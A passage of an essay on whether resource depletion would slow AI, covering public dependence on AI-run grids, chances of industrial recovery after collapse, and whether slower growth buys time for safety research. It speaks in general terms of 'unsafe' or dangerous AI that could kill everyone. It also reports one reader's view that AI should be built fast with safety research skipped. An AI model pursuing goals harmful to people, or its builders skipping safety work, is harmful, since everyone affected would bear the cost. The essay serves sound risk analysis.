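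The hopeful argument is strongest if scarcity arrives before anyone has an AI worth putting in charge, as KMO expected in 2007, because people could not yet depend on AI to plan for them. But on the timing estimates discussed earlier, scarcity is more likely to come after such an AI, and the AI of 2026 is already good enough for some governments to be tempted to put it in charge.

### If the AI succeeds, and if it fails

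The counterargument runs into a dilemma. If the AI solves depletion, the pressure to restrain AI ends with the shortage. If it cannot, people have less reason to trust it and may take back control.

Overcoming scarcity would weaken the hope that shortages would restrain AI, but the success might not last. Pueyo thought that resource limits would probably loosen just after superintelligence arrived, but that faster growth could soon use up the benefit. He argued that with extremely advanced technology, all the separate limits would merge into a limit on energy, because anyone with enough energy can recover metals scattered through the environment. Energy use is itself limited because it produces heat.

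People use about 20 terawatts. If they used 60 times as much from sources such as nuclear fusion, which add heat that would not otherwise reach the ground, the waste heat would warm the planet nearly as strongly as human activity does now. By a rough calculation, energy use growing at 3 percent a year would reach that level in about 139 years. At 30 percent, roughly the tenfold acceleration that some writers on superintelligence expect, it would take about 16 years. A new shortage would then arise, but AI would already have been in charge for those 16 years and achieved a great success, so people seem unlikely to choose that moment to restrain it.

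Failure is less clear-cut than the dilemma suggests, because people can depend on something they no longer trust. In the bottom row of the earlier table, the region is 5 units short with the AI running and would be 12.6 units short with neither the AI nor a backup. Residents experience only the shortage of 5, so they may blame the AI, vote to switch it off and then face the larger shortage. Or the supplier may say that things would have been much worse without its product, but suppliers would say this whether or not it was true. When the repair system breaks down in *The Machine Stops*, a famous lecturer tells people to wait patiently for it to recover because it has treated them so well in the past.

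An AI might also fail to find a plan that avoids cuts, and honestly report that none exists. People should probably trust its forecasts more after that, but they would have no more reason to leave it in charge, since the remaining question would be who has to go without.

The dilemma therefore leaves out an AI that helps a good deal without ending the shortage. The savings reported so far, often between 5 and 30 percent on a single task, look more like partial relief than a full solution. With such an AI, both the shortage and the dependence would continue, as the counterargument requires.

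A region could find out how much it depends on the AI by having people run its grid for a day in mild weather, when there is power to spare. The drill would also keep the backup crew in practice. It would cause almost no disruption with 115 units of supply, but with 100 it would mean cutting off some people's power, and few officials would approve that just to test a backup.

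## Whether restraint caused by scarcity would last and make AI safer

Even if shortages stopped AI before it became dangerous and before people depended on it, the fifth premise would still require the restraint to last, or at least to last until people had learned to make AI safe. Whether it would last that long depends largely on how much of the industry survives the interruption.

| | Slowdown of years | Lapse of generations | Permanent end |
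|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Many still work | Scrap | Scrap |
| Trained models | Many copies | Lost unless someone keeps recopying them | Lost |
| Written knowledge | Intact | Patchy but useful | Of little practical use |
| Institutions | Weakened | Mostly new ones | No industrial ones |
| What people must rebuild | Funding and some supply chains | Power, metals, precision industry, chipmaking | They never manage it |

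### A slowdown of years

A depression or a broken supply chain might hold AI back for five or ten years, but no shortage would erase every copy of the existing models. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes, so it fits on an ordinary hard drive, and about a dozen Blackwell chips have enough memory to run it. Companies would go bankrupt and some chip engineers would retire without training successors, but new owners could buy the data centers cheaply.

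AI has recovered from slumps before. Governments cut its funding in the 1970s after disappointing results, and the market for an early kind of commercial AI collapsed in the late 1980s. A small group of researchers kept working on neural networks while they were out of fashion, partly with Canadian money. Once faster chips and more data became available, neural networks took over the field within a few years of 2012. A severe shortage would be harder on researchers than those slumps, which disappointment caused, but it took very few people to keep the research going.

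Development could also resume abruptly. Methods could keep improving in the meantime, so five years without new data centers might delay dangerous AI by much less than five years.

### A lapse of generations

After several generations without industry, hardly any of today's chips would work. Hard drives usually fail within a decade or two, so trained models would survive only if someone kept copying them or had stored them on something more durable. In 2020 GitHub, a website where programmers share code, stored 21 terabytes of public code in a disused Arctic coal mine, on 186 reels of film that should last 1,000 years. At that density, a 2-terabyte model would fill about 18 reels, but nobody could run it without first rebuilding a computer industry.

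Old equipment would help only for a while. Lewis Dartnell, a British scientist who wrote a book about rebuilding civilization, warns in *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels* that solar panels lose about 1 percent of their output each year and would be useless after a few generations. At that rate, a panel would still produce 37 percent of its original output after a century, so corrosion and failed wiring would probably make it useless before the gradual loss of output did.

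Organizations would be harder to preserve than instructions. Alexander Rose, a former director of the Long Now Foundation, says in its *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* that an aqueduct is worthless without a society to maintain it. A chip factory also needs a society that can maintain it.

### Whether industry could start again

People have already mined the best ores near the surface and pumped the easiest oil. In the comments on *Why safety is not safe* (2009), a LessWrong post by rwallace, readers argued about what this means for a second industrial age. One thought that if this civilization failed, the game might be "permanently over," because people without modern machines could not reach the minerals that remain. Another replied that used steel is still steel, so the ruins would be a better source of metal than any ore in the ground. A third objected that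 use scatters metals, which makes them expensive to collect.

The objection applies to the traces of rare metals in a phone, but not to a steel bridge. Rich countries have roughly ten tons of steel per person in their buildings, vehicles and machines. If nine out of ten people died, each survivor would have about 100 tons, less whatever rusted away. Scrap would therefore be much more useful for building a steam engine than a chip factory.

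The dispute over energy is similar. Do the Math's *Shedding our Fossil Fuel Suit* suggests looking at what people had invented before 1712, when the first commercial steam engine began pumping water out of coal mines, because only those inventions are certain to be independent of fossil fuels. This test is strict, since it excludes hydroelectric dams, which burn no fuel once they are running. Brazil also smelts millions of tons of iron a year with charcoal from planted trees, though it uses diesel trucks to move the wood. According to Long Now, Dartnell thinks industrializing without fossil fuels might be possible but would be extremely difficult. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that materials matter as well as energy.

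The economist Robin Hanson is more confident of recovery, in a passage that Tomasik quotes in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk. Hanson expects survivors to regain today's population and productivity within 20,000 years once they can share innovations and grow as fast as early farmers did. He thinks lost resources would matter little, because past growth does not seem to have depended much on them. Tomasik doubts that this holds below some minimum, since an economy cannot grow with no resources at all. Even if Hanson is right, 20,000 years without AI would count as lasting restraint by any ordinary standard.

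### Rodriguez's estimates

Luisa Rodriguez, who studied civilizational collapse for the Forethought Foundation, gives the most detailed estimates in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*. She considered disasters that kill 50, 90 and 99.99 percent of people, and thought extinction fairly unlikely even in the worst case, which leaves 800,000 survivors. Leftover food and supplies would give them time to learn to farm, and scattered groups would probably not all fail at once. If 8 million survivors lived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group independently had a 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance that every group would die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000.

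Depletion does not fit these cases well. Survivors of a pandemic would still have full warehouses and fuel tanks, but depletion would have emptied many of them before the collapse. If groups all lacked the same fertilizer, their fates would be correlated. But a slow decline would give people longer to prepare.

Rodriguez also expected that if half of humanity died but buildings and the climate were unharmed, some regions would keep power, water and government going. This makes it less likely that AI would stay stopped, because a region that kept its power stations might keep its data centers too.

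In a separate draft, written in 2019 and 2020, she estimated how long it would take people thrown back to hunting and gathering to industrialize again. She expected farming to return quickly and guessed that industry would normally take another 10,000 years. She then adjusted the pace for what survivors would inherit:

| Factor | Effect on the pace |
|---|---|
| Leftover goods, set against depleted resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
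| Books and other surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Dislike of technology after the disaster | 0.9 to 1 times |

The low figures multiply to about 3 and the high ones to 90. Industry would therefore return in 100 to 3,700 years, or in 1,000 to 33,000 if Britain's industrial revolution was a lucky accident. Most of the gain comes from her figure for institutions and values, which she called very speculative. Without it, the first range becomes roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years.

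Her figure for resources is based on the assumption that depletion can at worst halve the pace. Anyone who believes that industry cannot start without cheap coal would set that figure to zero, making the whole product zero. Because the calculation starts from one side's answer, it does not settle the dispute about ores and fuels.

Rodriguez estimated a 97 to 99.99 percent chance that people would recover before a natural disaster wiped them out. By the time she published the draft more than two years later, she thought permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely than she had before, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for millennia.

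Readers disagreed with her in both directions. One expected recovery to take about 200 years, because he thought invention had always been the slow part and survivors would have books and broken machines to copy. A ruler who knew that airplanes were possible would also pay people to build them. Another reader worried that expensive fuel and minerals would keep economic growth below population growth, so that most people never rose above subsistence. This second argument supports lasting restraint better than the claim that everything useful is gone, because it requires only that resources be expensive.

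### Whether people would be more careful the second time

If industry did return, AI could return with it. If depletion had caused the collapse, survivors would have learned to be careful with oil and topsoil, but they would have no particular reason to fear AI. Rodriguez also doubted that a general aversion to technology would last, because every group of survivors would have to keep it up for centuries, even though any group could gain by dropping it.

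The new society might be less careful than this one. Tomasik considers today's world unusually humane by historical standards and describes a collapse as "a roll of the dice." He expects people in hard conditions to have less energy to care about others' suffering, and thinks rivalry would more reliably bring back technology than bring back democracy. One of Rodriguez's readers feared that a society that recovered with worse values would build them into its AI. Tomasik also mentions a disputed theory that suggests the opposite, since it holds that countries with less oil tend to be more democratic.

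### A permanent end to industry

Only a permanent, worldwide end to industrial technology would fully satisfy the fifth premise, because a single region with a river, plenty of scrap and a good library might be able to restart it.

A sudden collapse would also be a terrible way to avoid an AI disaster. If critical systems failed worldwide even after the mildest of the three disasters she considered, Rodriguez expected several tens of millions of people to survive in the long run by farming, hunting and gathering. If 50 million of today's 8 billion people survived, someone who cared only about people alive now should prefer the risk of AI unless it had more than a 99.4 percent chance of killing everyone. A decline over centuries, mostly through lower birth rates, would be much less cruel. Someone who cares most about future generations might also judge differently, since a farming humanity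 could last for hundreds of thousands of years.

### Whether a slower economy gives safety research more time

Even a temporary delay could be worth having if it gave people time to make AI safer. The best-known case that it would is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), which describes a race between "friendly AI," whose goals are good for people, and AI without such goals. He thought safety depended on a long chain of insights, each building on the last, so adding more people would not speed up the work much. Developers of unsafe AI could divide their work among many people and make up for weak theory with computing power, so slower growth would hold them back more. He wished unsafe AI were due in 2055 instead of 2035, but did not propose deliberately slowing the economy.

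In a comment on the post, Wei Dai, a computer engineer, imagined that unsafe AI takes 1,000 units of work and safe AI takes 2,000, and that people do 10 units a year on unsafe AI and 1 on safe AI. With no economic growth, unsafe AI arrives in 100 years. If growth speeds up both kinds of work by 5 percent a year, unsafe AI arrives in about 35 years. Dai preferred the slower world because it leaves more time for something to change the balance.

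In both of Dai's worlds, though, people have done only 100 units of safety work when unsafe AI arrives. More generally, let *a* be the pace of AI development in a poorer world and *f* the pace of safety research, each as a fraction of its normal pace. If dangerous AI would normally take *T* years, it now takes *T*/*a* years, and by then safety researchers have done as much work as they would normally do in *f* × *T*/*a* years. This is more than the *T* years of work they would otherwise have done only if *f* is greater than *a*.

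Yudkowsky's argument implies that f is greater than a, because safety researchers mostly need time to think. That was easier to believe in 2013, when he was thinking of mathematical theory. Researchers who test and examine frontier models also need chips and electricity. Another commenter thought safety research was a luxury in the short term, which prosperous societies are more willing to fund, whereas AI soon makes money. If so, a poorer society would cut safety research first, and f would be smaller than a.

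In *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, Katja Grace (2013) objected to a different step in Yudkowsky's case. She argued that growth saves people time on chores, so each researcher gets more done in a lifetime, which should especially help work that one person has to do in sequence. In a shortage, a safety researcher might spend the morning in line for fuel. AI developers would lose time too, so her objection weakens Yudkowsky's case without reversing it.

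Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argued in the comments that speeding up everything is neutral, so the effect of growth depends on what it does *not* speed up, such as aging, natural disasters and, to some extent, wars. A fast-growing world would go through fewer of these than a stagnant one before it reached dangerous AI. He gave Yudkowsky's chain of assumptions less than a 1 percent chance of being true. Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting it into enough steps and ignoring other routes to the same result. This warning also applies to the five premises of the hopeful argument, although they are harder to avoid than the steps in most such lists.

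The answer may also depend on how far ahead people look. In *Existential risk and economic growth*, a forum discussion of an economic model, one commenter noticed that faster growth seemed to raise the risk of extinction in the first hundred years. The model's graphs covered several centuries, but he thought people had only 20 to 100 years to deal with AI.

### The danger of stopping

In *Why safety is not safe*, rwallace argues that people notice violent dangers and overlook slow ones. The post opens in the year 3009 with a librarian who travels by horse cart and has read that people once flew to the moon. He dies without learning what went wrong, and much later the warming sun ends human life. As a real example, rwallace cites China, whose great ocean fleets of the early 15th century had vanished by the 16th for reasons historians still dispute. Europe kept exploring, but a single global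 civilization would have no outsider to take over if it stopped. People may therefore have only a limited time to spread into space.

The post mentions depletion only briefly, in a story where the oil ran out long ago, but its readers connected depletion to AI. One had read Dmitry Orlov, whose warnings of collapse led KMO to give up on the singularity. This reader instead concluded that somebody should build an AI quickly, before the oil ran out, and that safety research was a waste of effort. Belief in depletion can evidently make people more reckless about AI. Another reader replied that building an unfriendly AI would not improve matters. A third estimated a less than 1 percent chance that scarcity would halve average incomes in many rich countries within 50 years.

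If resources are running down, a long pause in all technology could leave people without the means to resume. But rwallace's argument is much stronger against a general halt than against a limit on AI. Governments could stop the largest training runs while engineers kept improving solar panels, mines and rockets. A severe shortage could hold back all of these at once, along with safety research. So rwallace's worry is a reason to prefer deliberate limits on AI to restraint caused by scarcity.

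### What a ten-year delay would be worth

Suppose a shortage delays dangerous AI by ten years but also halves the pace of safety research. If research slows only during those ten extra years, the delay adds five years' worth of research at the normal pace.

A shortage that starts soon would probably also halve the safety research that would have been done without it. If dangerous AI would otherwise take T years and the shortage delays it by ten, researchers would do (T + 10)/2 years' worth of work instead of T, which is a gain only if T is less than 10. The table compares this with a ten-year pause that governments negotiate while keeping safety research fully funded.

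| Years until dangerous AI without a delay | Safety work without a delay | With the shortage | With the funded pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6.5 | 13 |
| 7 | 7 | 8.5 | 17 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 20 | 15 | 30 |

A shortage helps most when dangerous AI is close, because there is less ordinary research for it to disrupt. But as the timing estimates showed, the closer dangerous AI is, the less likely a shortage is to come first.

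The gain in safety work could also become a loss. If better methods cut the delay from ten years to four, and dangerous AI was otherwise seven years away, researchers would do only 5.5 years' worth of work, less than the 7 they would have done without the shortage. They might also have only old models to study, and work on models close to the dangerous ones is probably more useful. Even a gain may not be enough. If making AI safe took 12 years' worth of research, the shortage in the seven-year row would only postpone the disaster, while the funded pause would leave time to spare. The delay would still benefit everyone who lived through those extra years, unless the shortage itself ruined or killed them.

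A negotiated pause could fail in other ways, such as a country cheating or a new government withdrawing. If the pause had a 50 percent chance of lasting ten years and otherwise collapsed immediately, it would still add five years of safety research on average. That is as much as the shortage adds in the most favorable case, and nobody would have to go without heating or food. Governments could also agree to keep the pause in place until researchers had shown that the next systems were safe, whereas a shortage ends when somebody finds more gas or copper, even if the safety research is unfinished.
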